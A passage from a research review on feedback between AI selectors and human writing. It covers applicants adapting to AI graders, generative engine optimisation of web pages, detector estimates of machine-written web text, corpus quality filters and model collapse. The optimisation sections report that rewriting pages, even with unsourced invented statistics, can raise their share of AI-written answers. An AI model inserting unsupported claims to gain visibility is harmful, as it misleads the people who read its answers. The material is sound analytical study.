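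The evidence from real applicants is weaker. Goergen and colleagues posted two versions of an event-planning job on the freelancing site Upwork, one promising assessment by an AI and the other by a human recruiter. Among the 278 applicants, those told to expect an AI rated themselves 4.41 on average on a scale from intuitive to analytical, compared with 4.02 for those told to expect a human, but the site did not allow true random assignment. In a survey of 1,421 applicants who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test, those who suspected an algorithm more strongly also reported adjusting their behaviour more. The correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in reported adjustment.

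All of these outcomes are ratings and rankings. Someone who calls themselves analytical may still write the same cover letter, so the experiments show a change in self-presentation but don't show whether people's prose changes.

#### What people write for an AI grader

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to describe 20 photographs of everyday scenes in 150 to 400 characters each. They told 105 of them that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the other 103 that a graduate student would. Neither group knew about the other. A caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% of captions for the same photograph that were graded the same way, so participants had no reason to expect more bonuses from a lenient grader.

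The experiment's web page recorded whether participants pasted in text. They did so for 20.1% of captions when ChatGPT was the grader and 10.4% when the grader was human. They also wrote longer captions for ChatGPT, averaging 251 characters compared with 229, and spent less time on each, 85 seconds compared with 94. Both groups could have used a chatbot equally easily, so convenience alone doesn't explain the gap.

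However, pasting is only a sign of outside help, and a few people did most of it. Twenty-six participants pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, so they produced roughly three-quarters or more of all the pasted captions. Almog and colleagues offered participants a $1 bonus for correctly predicting whether a detector would flag any of their captions as AI-generated, and half of these 26 predicted a flag. The reported p-value for the difference is below 0.0001, but a rough calculation that counts people instead of captions gives a value closer to 0.03. The difference is probably real, though much less certain than the reported p-value suggests.

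Almog and colleagues think the human graders discouraged pasting, since people may expect a person to disapprove of AI help. An AI grader could also have encouraged it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects because nobody wrote without a grader. Replacing human graders with AI would increase pasting either way. But people who paste because no human will see it aren't responding to a preference for machine prose, and would probably keep pasting if the AI grader lost that preference.

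The participants also adapted to a partly wrong idea of their graders, as people did in the work of Goergen and colleagues. ChatGPT gave captions written for a human an average of 6.32 out of 9, but captions written for ChatGPT only 6.05. Participants wrote shorter captions for human graders, but an extra 100 characters was worth about one point with the humans and half a point with ChatGPT. The human graders even gave higher marks to captions with pasted text.

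### Optimising pages for AI search

Publishers can adapt more deliberately by editing a page so that it features more prominently in AI-written answers. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "generative engine optimization" for this in *GEO*. For each query, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results and had it write an answer with citations. They then used a language model to rewrite one of the five pages and generated new answers. They tried nine kinds of rewrite, including adding quotations, adding statistics, simplifying the language and repeating keywords from the query.

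Their main measure is the page's share of the answer, with earlier sentences counting for more:

visibility = sum of [words in each sentence citing the page × e^(−position ÷ number of sentences)] ÷ total words in the answer

In a ten-sentence answer, a word in the first sentence counts for 0.90 and a word in the last for 0.37. If a sentence cites several pages, each gets an equal share of its words. Aggarwal and colleagues then rescaled the five pages' shares to add up to 100%. Adding quotations raised the rewritten page's average share from 19.3% to 27.2%. This relative gain of 41% is the source of the widely repeated claim that optimisation can raise visibility by up to 40%.

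The gain applies only to pages that the model has already received, and the additions don't have to be true. In one published example, a rewrite added an unsourced claim that the use of robots had increased by 70%, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. A smaller test on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, found gains of up to 22% on the main measure. That test used 200 examples and uploaded the texts as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies.

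#### Weaker effects in later tests

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the same methods on about 1,900 queries in six subject areas. It measured how many places earlier a model cited a page after the rewrite. The table compares the two sets of results, using GPT-4o-mini's answers for *C-SEO Bench*. The last row shows the effect of moving the unedited page to the top of the material that the model reads.

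| Change to the page | Share of answer, Aggarwal and colleagues (19.3% before) | Places gained, shopping | Places gained, web questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | 27.2% | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | −0.07 | −0.53 |
| Improve fluency | 24.7% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Cite sources | 24.6% | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Simplify language | 22.0% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Use an authoritative tone | 21.3% | 0.11 | −0.04 |
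| Move to the top of the model's reading | not tested | 2.77 | 0.87 |

Only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a statistically significant gain. All three were in shopping or video games and used one of two methods that Puerto and colleagues had added. One combines the earlier rewrites, and the other puts a summary for the model at the top of the page. No method worked when Claude 3.5 Haiku was the answering model.

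The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because a model can devote more words to a page without citing it earlier. Puerto and colleagues also say that the position-adjusted scores in the original study generally fell, but in the published table, eight of the nine methods raised them.

Rewriting can also make a page harder to find. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a test that ran the whole process, from search to final citation, on 171,003 documents. Rewriting only the body text made pages 16% less likely to survive the re-ranking stage and 6% less likely to be cited. These figures imply that rewritten pages that reached the model were cited roughly 12% more often (0.94 ÷ 0.84). The rewrite helped at the stage that Aggarwal and colleagues had tested, but the losses at earlier stages outweighed that gain.

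Automated methods may do better than hand-written recipes for rewriting text. *E-GEO* (2025) matched 13,746 shopping queries with Amazon listings and tried 15 such recipes. According to Martinez, ten of them made no difference or did harm. A program that repeatedly improved its own rewriting instructions beat all 15, and its final instructions were similar across product types. If many sellers used such programs, their listings could become more alike.

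As more pages adopt a method, each gains less from it. Puerto and colleagues found that the average benefit shrank towards zero when every competing page used the same rewrite, because one page can rise only if another falls. The effect on the pool doesn't shrink in the same way, because all the pages have been rewritten by the time none of them gains.

#### Do publishers respond?

Companies already pay for this kind of optimisation. In *Position*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the websites and blogs of four firms that sell it, including Profound and AirOps. These firms repeatedly query chatbots to see which pages the chatbots cite. They then use language models to write content that matches likely questions, and place it on clients' websites and on outside sites such as Reddit. Clients who pay for visibility in AI answers are clearly trying to influence an AI selector, and convenience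 or exposure can't explain why they pay. But the firms' marketing doesn't show how much text they have changed, or what their clients would have published otherwise.

Wen and colleagues argue that the practice creates three risks. First, a chatbot reads only a limited number of pages, so a small change in ranking can add or remove a source for many users at once. In their small test of 30 pairs of questions, rewording a question always changed the websites that Gemini models cited. Second, a chatbot may present a review written to promote a product as neutral evidence, which gives firms that hide their motives an advantage over firms that buy labelled advertisements. Third, academic tests may miss much of the real effect, because they usually edit one page in a fixed collection, while commercial services also try to get content found and spread it across other sites. The weak benchmark results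 could therefore understate what these services achieve. *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) lists newer work on competing optimisers and on detecting optimised content.

Evidence that optimisation brings readers is scarce. Martinez describes a study of one website where visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after some pages were optimised. Visits to the untreated pages had already risen 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. After accounting for such trends, the researchers estimated that optimisation had multiplied visits by 1.82, but they couldn't rule out chance when they checked this against periods without intervention (p = 0.16). A publisher who looked only at the total would have greatly overestimated the benefit and might have kept optimising as a result.

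### Changes in language without a selector

People have begun to use AI-associated language even in speech, according to research by Yakura and colleagues that Abdulhai and colleagues cite. Most conversations have no AI selector, so exposure to AI language is the simpler explanation, although some speakers may be reading from scripts that a chatbot helped write. To link the change to selection, researchers would have to show that it is larger among people whose words an AI ranks or grades.

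Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote essays about whether money leads to happiness. A randomly chosen 55 could use GPT-4o-mini, and the other 45 wrote without a model. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. This is a relative increase, so if 20 of every 100 essays would otherwise be neutral, about 34 would be neutral with heavy use. Heavy users were also more likely to say that their essay was less creative and not in their own voice.

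The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. Of the 55 people with access, 27 were heavy users and 28 were light users, including people who refused to let the model generate any of the essay. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write, and they might have written neutral essays anyway.

A second experiment avoids this problem because the researchers controlled the editing. They took 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021 and had three language models revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. When the students revised their essays, they made small changes in varied directions. The models made larger changes, all in a similar direction, and produced essays unlike any the students had written.

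Even when asked to correct only the grammar, a model could change an argument. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and that America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the first claim, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready and removed the "perhaps".

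People who edit a model's draft don't fully restore their own style either. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 81 people writing personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. Each person wrote some texts alone and edited a model's draft for others. Editing moved the drafts towards the person's own style, but the edited texts remained closer to the model's. They were also more alike in style than the texts people wrote alone. Yet participants felt that the edited texts represented them as well as their unaided writing did.

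None of these experiments isolates the effect of selection, because no AI judged the essays or vows and nobody gained by pleasing one. They show how far convenience alone can shift a text. They also show why imitation is hard to detect, since machine-like phrasing may come from an AI draft that the writer sincerely considers their own.

### Pressures against machine-written text

Human readers can penalise text they think a machine wrote. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed 7,462 applications to a master's programme in public policy that banned generative AI and had human admissions officers read the essays. A detector flagged almost no essays before ChatGPT, but by 2025, 56% of applicants had submitted at least one mainly machine-written essay. AI writing therefore spread rapidly without an AI selector and against the programme's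 rules.

AI use also spread even though it was associated with a lower chance of admission. In the 2023 and 2024 admissions cycles, each machine-written essay was associated with a chance 1.5 percentage points lower, after adjustment for differences between applicants. Applicants who used AI submitted 2.32 such essays on average, for a total of about 3.5 points. AI also improved the essays, mainly in grammar, style and clarity, which offset part of the penalty. Among essays of similar quality, the penalty was 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for a typical AI user. Other differences between applicants could explain some of this, although the adjustment included around 400 variables.

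In an experiment, five admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed were machine-written. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for measured quality and for whether the detector had flagged the essay. The officers' guesses were better than chance but far from reliable, so some applicants who wrote their own essays probably received lower ratings too. Almog and colleagues cite Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, who similarly found that people assessing applications for an NGO marked down cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT, though nobody had told them to.

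Writers who expect such a penalty can hide the signs of AI use. Geng and Trotta describe authors dropping words that had become known as markers of AI writing. Dropping these words is the opposite of imitating AI, but authors who do it may still use models and either delete the words themselves or ask the chatbot to avoid them. Studies that estimate AI use from vocabulary would then undercount it.

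*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) tested whether the threat of detection changes how people write. Twenty-one people wrote opinion pieces on remote work with a chatbot's help, and 12 of them saw a warning that an AI detector would scan the result. Both groups mostly submitted the chatbot's text word for word, and no measured feature of their writing clearly differed between the groups. Other people then compared pieces from the two groups and picked the warned writer's piece as the human one 54% of the time. The 1,999 comparisons reused only 41 documents, so a few unusually natural pieces could have produced that result. The warning also carried no penalty, so a student who risks failing a course might respond differently.

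A further problem with cover letters is that employers may give them less weight. A letter tailored to one job used to take effort, so employers could learn something from it about the applicant's interest and ability. Galdin and Silbert argue that letters lose their value as signals once anyone can generate them. Employers who notice this can rely more on tests, interviews or past work, and an AI selector's preferences in prose would then matter less, however strong they were. Organisations do change their procedures in response to AI writing. For example, the programme that Isley and colleagues studied overhauled its admissions process after seeing their results.

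### Which response has causal evidence

Of the three responses, only handing over the writing has been causally linked to an AI judge. The evidence comes from an experiment by Almog and colleagues, which used pasting as a stand-in for outside help and may have measured people's reluctance to paste in front of a human. There is no such evidence for imitation of a model's style. Goergen and colleagues showed that people describe themselves differently when an AI assesses them, but did not measure style. For AI search, experiments have shown that editing a page can change how a model uses it once the model has received it. Some publishers are almost certainly trying to adapt, given the market for optimisation, but no experiment has yet measured how much they change their pages because an AI selects them.

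## Tracing machine-written text into training corpora

Text that writers adapt to suit an AI selector can change later models only if it enters their training data. A page must first be crawled and then pass several filters, each of which can raise or lower the share of machine-written text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) document this process in unusual detail in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They built the open corpus FineWeb from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive, and then filtered it again to make a smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu.

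| Step | What it does | Text left (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction and basic filters | Separates the main text from menus and code, and drops adult sites, non-English pages and repetitive text | 36 |
| Deduplication | Keeps one page from each group of near-copies within a snapshot | 20 |
| Further rules | Drop pages with few complete sentences, or with many repeated or very short lines | 15 |
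| Quality classifier | Keeps pages that a small model rates as educational | 1.3 |

A filter's effect on the machine-written share depends on its selection multiplier, which is the survival rate of machine-written pages divided by that of human-written pages. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 pages of each kind and keeps 30% of the machine-written pages and 20% of the human-written ones. The multiplier is 1.5, and the resulting corpus has 300 machine-written and 200 human-written pages, making it 60% machine-written. If the rates were reversed, the multiplier would be 0.67 and the corpus would be 40% machine-written. A much stricter filter that kept 3% and 2% would also produce a corpus that is 60% machine-written, because the multiplier would still be 1.5.

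### Does search rank affect what is crawled?

None of FineWeb's steps uses a page's search rank. Rank could still indirectly affect which pages are included, because pages that rank well get more readers, some of those readers link to them, and crawlers find pages by following links.

Most of the crawl comes from sites with few important links. When Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by their links, the two least central tiers held 70.5% of the pages in August 2026. Those tiers also accounted for 78.8% of the growth in the machine-written share since December 2021. Nearly all of that contribution came from a rising machine-written share within the tiers rather than from the tiers getting bigger. Sites like these usually have little visibility in search, so the growth in their machine-written share looks more like the result of cheap production than of search engines ranking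 machine-written text higher. But small sites may also have the most to gain from trying to rank higher in search.

Some older corpora depended more directly on what people had seen and liked. According to Penedo and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma, a score based on users' votes. For GPT-3, it filtered Common Crawl with a classifier trained on those pages, Wikipedia and books. If a page gained an advantage in AI search and people then shared it, a corpus built this way could be more likely to include it.

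The crawl also misses some human writing before any filter runs. Axios reports that some paywalled sites, whose articles are presumably human-written, block Common Crawl. It also can't reach posts behind a login. Both gaps probably raise the machine-written share of the text it collects.

### How much machine-written text is there to collect?

The best-known estimate, from Graphite, puts the machine-written share of newly published articles at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025, 50.9% in the last quarter of that year and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite drew 55,400 pages at random from Common Crawl. Each page had to be in English, contain at least 100 words, give a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026, and carry the hidden markup that identifies an article. Three commercial detectors classified every article, and Graphite averaged the results.

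The small changes between these quarters are probably noise. About 39,700 of the articles date from after ChatGPT's release. If they are spread evenly, each quarter has around 3,000, which gives a margin of error of nearly 2 percentage points.

Detector error has little effect on the estimate if Graphite's tests are representative. The detectors wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of the articles published before ChatGPT. On average, they missed 0.1% to 2.0% of the articles that Graphite generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Correcting for both errors lowers the estimate from 49.9% to about 49.6%. But the generated articles were unedited, and Graphite did not measure how well the detectors handle drafts that a person has edited. *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, Graphite's earlier version of the series, relied on one detector with a false-positive rate of 4.2%,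 and its estimates were 3.3 points higher on average.

A corpus builder collects old pages as well as new ones, and many pages that are not articles. Visokay and colleagues' figure of about 24% for August 2026 is therefore closer to what a single crawl supplies. It depends much more heavily on correcting for detector error. The basic correction is:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

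Visokay and colleagues estimated the false-positive rate from crawls made before 2022, when the web contained very little machine-written text. Their main detector flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in those crawls and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. To check that these flags were mistakes, they ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged only two. If the main detector now flagged 35% of bilingual pages and caught 72% of the machine-written ones, the true machine-written share would be (35 − 28.5) ÷ (72 − 28.5), or about 15%. Their statistical model makes this kind of adjustment for many groups of pages at once.

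The detection rate is harder to establish because nobody knows which current web pages a model wrote. Visokay and colleagues measured it on collections of labelled texts, leaving out those that resembled the detector's training data. Including them would have raised the apparent detection rate for fully machine-written English from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the estimated share by roughly a fifth. For other languages, the detector caught only 36.3% of test texts, all written by models from around 2023. The estimate for those languages, 17.0% of pages, is therefore much less certain than the 32.8% for English-only pages.

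Even the English figure is in dispute. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, the Pew study, used the same open detector on English pages that Common Crawl had collected a month earlier. They found signs of AI authorship on 10%, less than a third of Visokay and colleagues' estimate. Three differences could contribute to the gap:

- **Missed pages.** The Pew figure includes no correction for machine-written pages that the detector missed. With a detection rate of 72% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the correction would raise 10% only to about 13%.
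- **Short pages.** Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with less than 500 characters of main text, which, together with unreadable pages, made up 42% of everything crawled. If all the excluded pages were human-written, their English figure would fall to about 19%.
- **Text and threshold.** According to the Pew Research Center's methodology, the detector read each page's full body text, which can include menus and other boilerplate. The researchers also chose a cut-off that brought the results close to those of a commercial detector.

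The Pew researchers found that the open detector and the commercial one agreed on 96% of pages. But most pages are human-written, so two detectors would often agree by chance. On a scale that discounts chance agreement, where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.61. Until someone explains the gap between the two studies, the machine-written share of English pages in a current crawl could be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

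Combining old and new snapshots lowers either figure. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply that a corpus that weighted every crawl from January 2019 to August 2026 equally would be only about 6% machine-written. FineWeb removes duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots, so a page that has been online for ten years can appear many times, while one published last month can appear only once or twice. This gives more weight to older text, almost all of which was written by people.

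### Language filters, rules and near-copies

Filters that ignore authorship can still change the machine-written share. FineWeb's language filter keeps pages that a classifier identifies as English with a score of at least 0.65. By Visokay and colleagues' estimates, removing pages in other languages would raise the machine-written share from 24% to about 28% if the filter kept all bilingual pages and to about 33% if it removed them all.

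Layout rules probably favour machine-written articles too. FineWeb drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters. Together, these rules removed about 22% of the tokens in a test crawl. A chatbot asked for an article usually produces full paragraphs, which pass easily. Song lyrics and some forum threads may fail even though people wrote them.

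Penedo and colleagues developed these rules on crawls from 2013 and 2019, before chatbots. They compared two sets of pages from the 2013 crawl and found more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted text in the poorer set. A spammer who uses a chatbot to write fluent paragraphs avoids many of those faults. None of the tests included data on who wrote the pages, so the rules' actual multiplier is unknown.

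Deduplication removes copies but can miss paraphrases. FineWeb breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and estimates what share of them two pages have in common. To do this quickly, it computes 112 short numerical fingerprints per page and sorts them into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If s is the share of sequences in common, the chance of a match is:

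1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Two pages that share 75% of their five-word sequences have about a 77% chance of being matched as duplicates, compared with only about 5% for pages that share half. If a site copies a gadget review word for word, FineWeb will probably drop either the copy or the original, because it keeps one page at random from each group of duplicates. It will usually keep a version reworded by a chatbot, since rewording breaks up most five-word sequences.

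Some pipelines add semantic deduplication, which uses an embedding model to find texts with nearly identical meanings and keeps only one. This can catch a close paraphrase that FineWeb's method misses. It can also remove machine-written pages that had no common source, if a language model wrote much the same thing each time.

### How AI judgment enters the quality filter

An AI system's preferences determine later models' training data most directly through the quality classifier. To build FineWeb-Edu's classifier, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They prompted it to award points criterion by criterion and to focus on primary and middle school knowledge, so that highly technical pages would not dominate.

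Scoring the whole corpus with such a large model would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a much smaller model to predict its scores, using 410,000 of the scored pages and holding back 50,000 for testing. They ran the small model over all of FineWeb and kept pages with a rounded score of 3 or more. The small model scored 82% on a measure that combines the share of the right pages it found with the share of its choices that were right. The test treated Llama's scores as correct, so if Llama overrates a certain style, a classifier that copies the error gets a better result.

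The filter improves models' scores on the usual tests. A small model trained on FineWeb-Edu answered 57% of questions correctly on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 46% for one trained on FineWeb. Developers therefore have a good reason to use such filters even if the filters favour machine-written prose.

The classifier's preference for certain subjects may filter out machine-written text. FineWeb-Edu has more pages about education, history and culture than FineWeb, and fewer about business, entertainment and travel. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of .com pages contain AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. If commercial pages score poorly because of their subject, filtering them out also removes a good deal of machine-written text. A preference for machine-like style could offset this loss, but neither study measures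 the net effect.

The classifier for DCLM, another open corpus, learned to separate examples of high-quality text from ordinary web pages. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), these examples included machine-written instruction data, which pairs requests with the kind of answers a chatbot should give. *GneissWeb* (2025) identifies this data as OpenHermes-2.5 and reports that the other examples were high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

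This classifier is a fastText model, which relies on words and short word sequences. It could learn to favour clear explanations, but it could also learn to favour words common in chatbot answers, because both help it tell the examples apart. The Reddit posts should weaken any preference for chatbot wording, since people wrote them. No one has measured how strongly DCLM's filter favours machine-written pages over human-written pages of equal quality.

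Other developers have reused both methods. *GneissWeb* combines the DCLM classifier with a second one trained partly on synthetic text and partly on pages that a language model rated as educational. For an Arabic corpus, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes using Qwen2.5-72B to score 100,000 pages on the same 0-to-5 scale. If these scoring models favour the same kinds of page, those kinds will survive in corpora that different organisations built separately.

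### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether style alone can get a page past such a filter. They had Qwen2.5-72B rewrite 100,000 random pages from FineWeb like Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep the information and change only its presentation. Three classifiers then scored both versions of each page.

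| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Pages that rose from 2 or below to 3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The figure for FineWeb-Edu is about 7% in the abstract but 6% in the detailed results. Average scores from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose in all 26 subject areas, so the effect isn't limited to pages that already resembled an encyclopaedia.

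A gain of 6% of all pages is large for such a strict filter. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. If it keeps a similar share of pages, and if no page falls below the threshold after rewriting, the survival rate would rise from 9% to 15%, a multiplier of about 1.7. Some rewritten pages probably lose points, so the true multiplier is likely lower.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also examined whether the error came from the classifier or from Llama 3.1 70B, the language model whose scores it was trained on. Three master's students rated each of 100 documents using the same criteria as the model, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower. This suggests that the model's scores were already too high. But the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

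The experiment can't separate the effect of machine phrasing from that of encyclopaedic structure, because it includes no pages that people rewrote in Wikipedia style or that a model rewrote in another style. A plain opening definition might raise the score whoever wrote it. The classifiers also use a model that reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so a rewrite could score higher because it puts the main facts first. Most machine-written pages on the web do not imitate Wikipedia, and a sales page written by a chatbot may gain nothing. Still, the test shows that a cheap rewrite can help a publisher get text into training data.

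### When human text survives better

Other filters can give human text the advantage. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared human comments from 2018 and 2019 with machine-written comments on about 7,500 YouTube videos. They used 35 language models to create several sets of machine comments. In the simplest set, one model wrote all the comments on a video. In the most varied set, up to about 15 models wrote them. Each model wrote from one assigned angle, such as a technical comparison or a joke, and some models shared an angle.

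Comments are much shorter than typical training documents, so Tripto and colleagues first combined them into longer ones. They then applied five filters modelled on published pipelines:

1. Remove documents that share long passages with an earlier document. In this experiment, the step removed nothing.
2. Remove the 1% that are hardest to read.
3. Remove documents with an abnormal number of tokens per character, which can be a sign of corrupted text.
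4. Remove documents whose perplexity is more than two standard deviations from the average.
5. Remove documents that are nearly identical in meaning to an earlier one.

The human comments and the most varied machine set had the largest shares of documents survive. Tripto and colleagues conclude that diversity helps text survive. On their measure of variety in meaning, human comments scored 0.65, the most varied machine set 0.62 and the single-model set 0.56. The single-model comments also repeated phrases far more often than the human ones.

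Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. In general,

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Text from a language model tends to have low perplexity because models usually choose likely words. The filter in this experiment, which used the small model GPT-2, removes text at both extremes. It can therefore cut very predictable machine prose, and also human comments full of slang or typing errors.

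Perplexity filters can also favour machine-written text. Penedo and colleagues describe an older pipeline that keeps only text with low perplexity under a simple model trained on Wikipedia, which favours predictable, encyclopaedic prose. A two-sided filter, which removes text with very high or very low perplexity, can also come to favour machine-written text because its cut-offs depend on the collection's average. As machine-written text takes up more of the pool, unusual human writing ends up further from that average.

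Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to web pages. Tripto and colleagues combined short human comments in order of posting, so one document could contain several people's words. Each machine document came from a single model, and those in the most varied set had a target length of 40 words, compared with 200 for the human ones. These differences in length and number of writers could affect both perplexity and similarity. YouTube comments also differ greatly from the articles and product pages that publishers optimise.

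Tripto and colleagues scored the documents with two quality classifiers and compared the results, but did not use the scores to remove any documents either. Educational scores were similarly low for human and machine comments, so a filter like FineWeb-Edu's would probably discard most of both. On general quality, the less varied machine sets clustered in the middle category, while human documents were more spread out. A filter that drops only the lowest category might therefore favour machine text, while one that keeps only the highest might favour human text.

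These findings are compatible with the Wikipedia-style test. A classifier that scores each page separately can rate a rewritten page above its original, while a filter that compares pages with one another removes some of a large batch of similar machine-written pages. Tripto and colleagues also found that machine comments lost variety faster than human ones as the number per video grew. If many publishers use the same model to write about the same subject, deduplication by meaning could remove a growing share of their pages, while FineWeb's method, which compares only wording, would remove far fewer.

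### What leading laboratories do not disclose

All of this evidence comes from open corpora or experiments that imitate them. Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers often treat their methods for building corpora as trade secrets, and cited Llama 3 and Mixtral as models that anyone could download but whose training data remained private. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own web crawlers, so Common Crawl is only a rough guide to what they collect.

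For Llama 3, Meta used a quality classifier trained on an earlier Llama model's judgments, but it did not release the details of that training, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*. Outsiders would need those details, the classifier's threshold and the weight given to each source to estimate how much machine-written web text the model learned from. They would also need to know whether Meta used a detector to remove suspected machine-written pages.

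Machine-written text in a laboratory's corpus would not by itself establish this link of the loop, because developers also add such text on purpose. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz cite two projects that filtered web pages and then had language models rephrase them in Wikipedia style. This text enters the corpus without a search engine favouring it or a publisher adapting to a selector. A laboratory could distinguish the two sources by reporting the machine-written share of its web crawl before and after each filter, and counting its own synthetic text separately. It could publish those percentages without releasing the corpus.

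## Working out what repeated selection does to later models

Machine-written text that passes a corpus builder's filters contributes to the loop only if training on it changes the next model. Researchers have studied this last step mostly with mathematics and small models, because retraining a leading model dozens of times would be too expensive. Most early studies left out selectors, so they provide a baseline for judging the effect of adding one.

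### Training on model output without a selector

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen to future GPT models once language models had written much of the text online. They concluded that training indiscriminately on model output causes irreversible defects, including the loss of rare content. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) summarises the three sources of error they identified: a finite sample misses some rare content, the model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best version the model could represent. Each new model inherits the errors of the last one and adds its own.

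The outcome depends heavily on whether developers keep the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tested both replacing the real data with model output in each round and adding the output to everything collected so far. Accumulating the data prevented collapse. Developers who combine old and new crawls, as the makers of FineWeb did, are closer to the second case. However, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulation can still leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone, because synthetic data come to make up so much of the total.

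By 2025, researchers were also disputing what "collapse" means. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* had already found at least four related phenomena in the literature: error that grows without limit, output that concentrates on one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and artifacts that get stronger from one model to the next. A model can avoid unlimited error and still produce only a few types of output. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposed that a process collapses if, after enough rounds, the model is almost certain to end up at least some fixed distance from the truth, however large the samples. The argument for this definition is that a developer goes through only one sequence of training runs, so an average over many possible sequences is a poor guide to the model they will get.

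Another paper from that year, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), argues that the debate neglects how long collapse takes. In its simplest case, the model is just a histogram, which a developer refits in each round to D samples from the previous histogram. Chance eventually eliminates every outcome but one, and the expected number of rounds is proportional to

D × entropy of the starting distribution,

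where the entropy is log N for N equally common outcomes. With a billion samples per round and 1,000 outcomes, total collapse would take billions of rounds. Taken at face value, the paper concludes, this model implies virtually no present threat. Rare content can disappear much sooner. An outcome that should turn up three times in a billion samples has about a 5% chance of not turning up at all in the first round, and then it can't come back.

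### When the feedback stays stable

Two years before the collapse paper appeared in *Nature*, *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gave a condition under which bias in such a process stays limited. In its example, two-thirds of a set of photos of female health workers are labeled "nurse", and nothing in the photos shows who is a doctor and who is a nurse. A model that always gives the most likely label will label every new woman a nurse, and once users post those labeled photos online, the next training set will contain a larger share of "nurse" labels. A model that assigns labels at random in the proportions it learned will label two-thirds of the women nurses and leave the ratio unchanged.

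To generalise this, suppose that each round adds m examples labelled by people and k examples labelled by the current model to the existing data. Suppose also that the model's output never differs from its training data by more than δ on some measure, such as the share of nurses. Then, however many rounds follow, the total shift is at most

(m + k) ÷ m × δ.

If people and the model label the same number of new examples, the shift can't exceed twice δ. If the model labels nine in ten of them, the limit is ten times δ, so an error of one percentage point could grow to ten points.

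The experiments are consistent with this explanation. A simple image classifier remained stable, while a system that labels activities and people in photos became considerably more gender-biased. A language model continuing toxic prompts became more toxic and repetitive, but much less so when it sampled its words at random than when it used beam search, which looks for the most probable text. Chatbots usually sample, which helps limit these changes.

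A selector can break the condition even if the model samples perfectly. Taori and Hashimoto assume that the model's output enters the next dataset unfiltered. If a selector admits only the text it prefers, the dataset no longer represents the model's output, and the selector's preference becomes part of δ.

### How choosing among samples changes the next model

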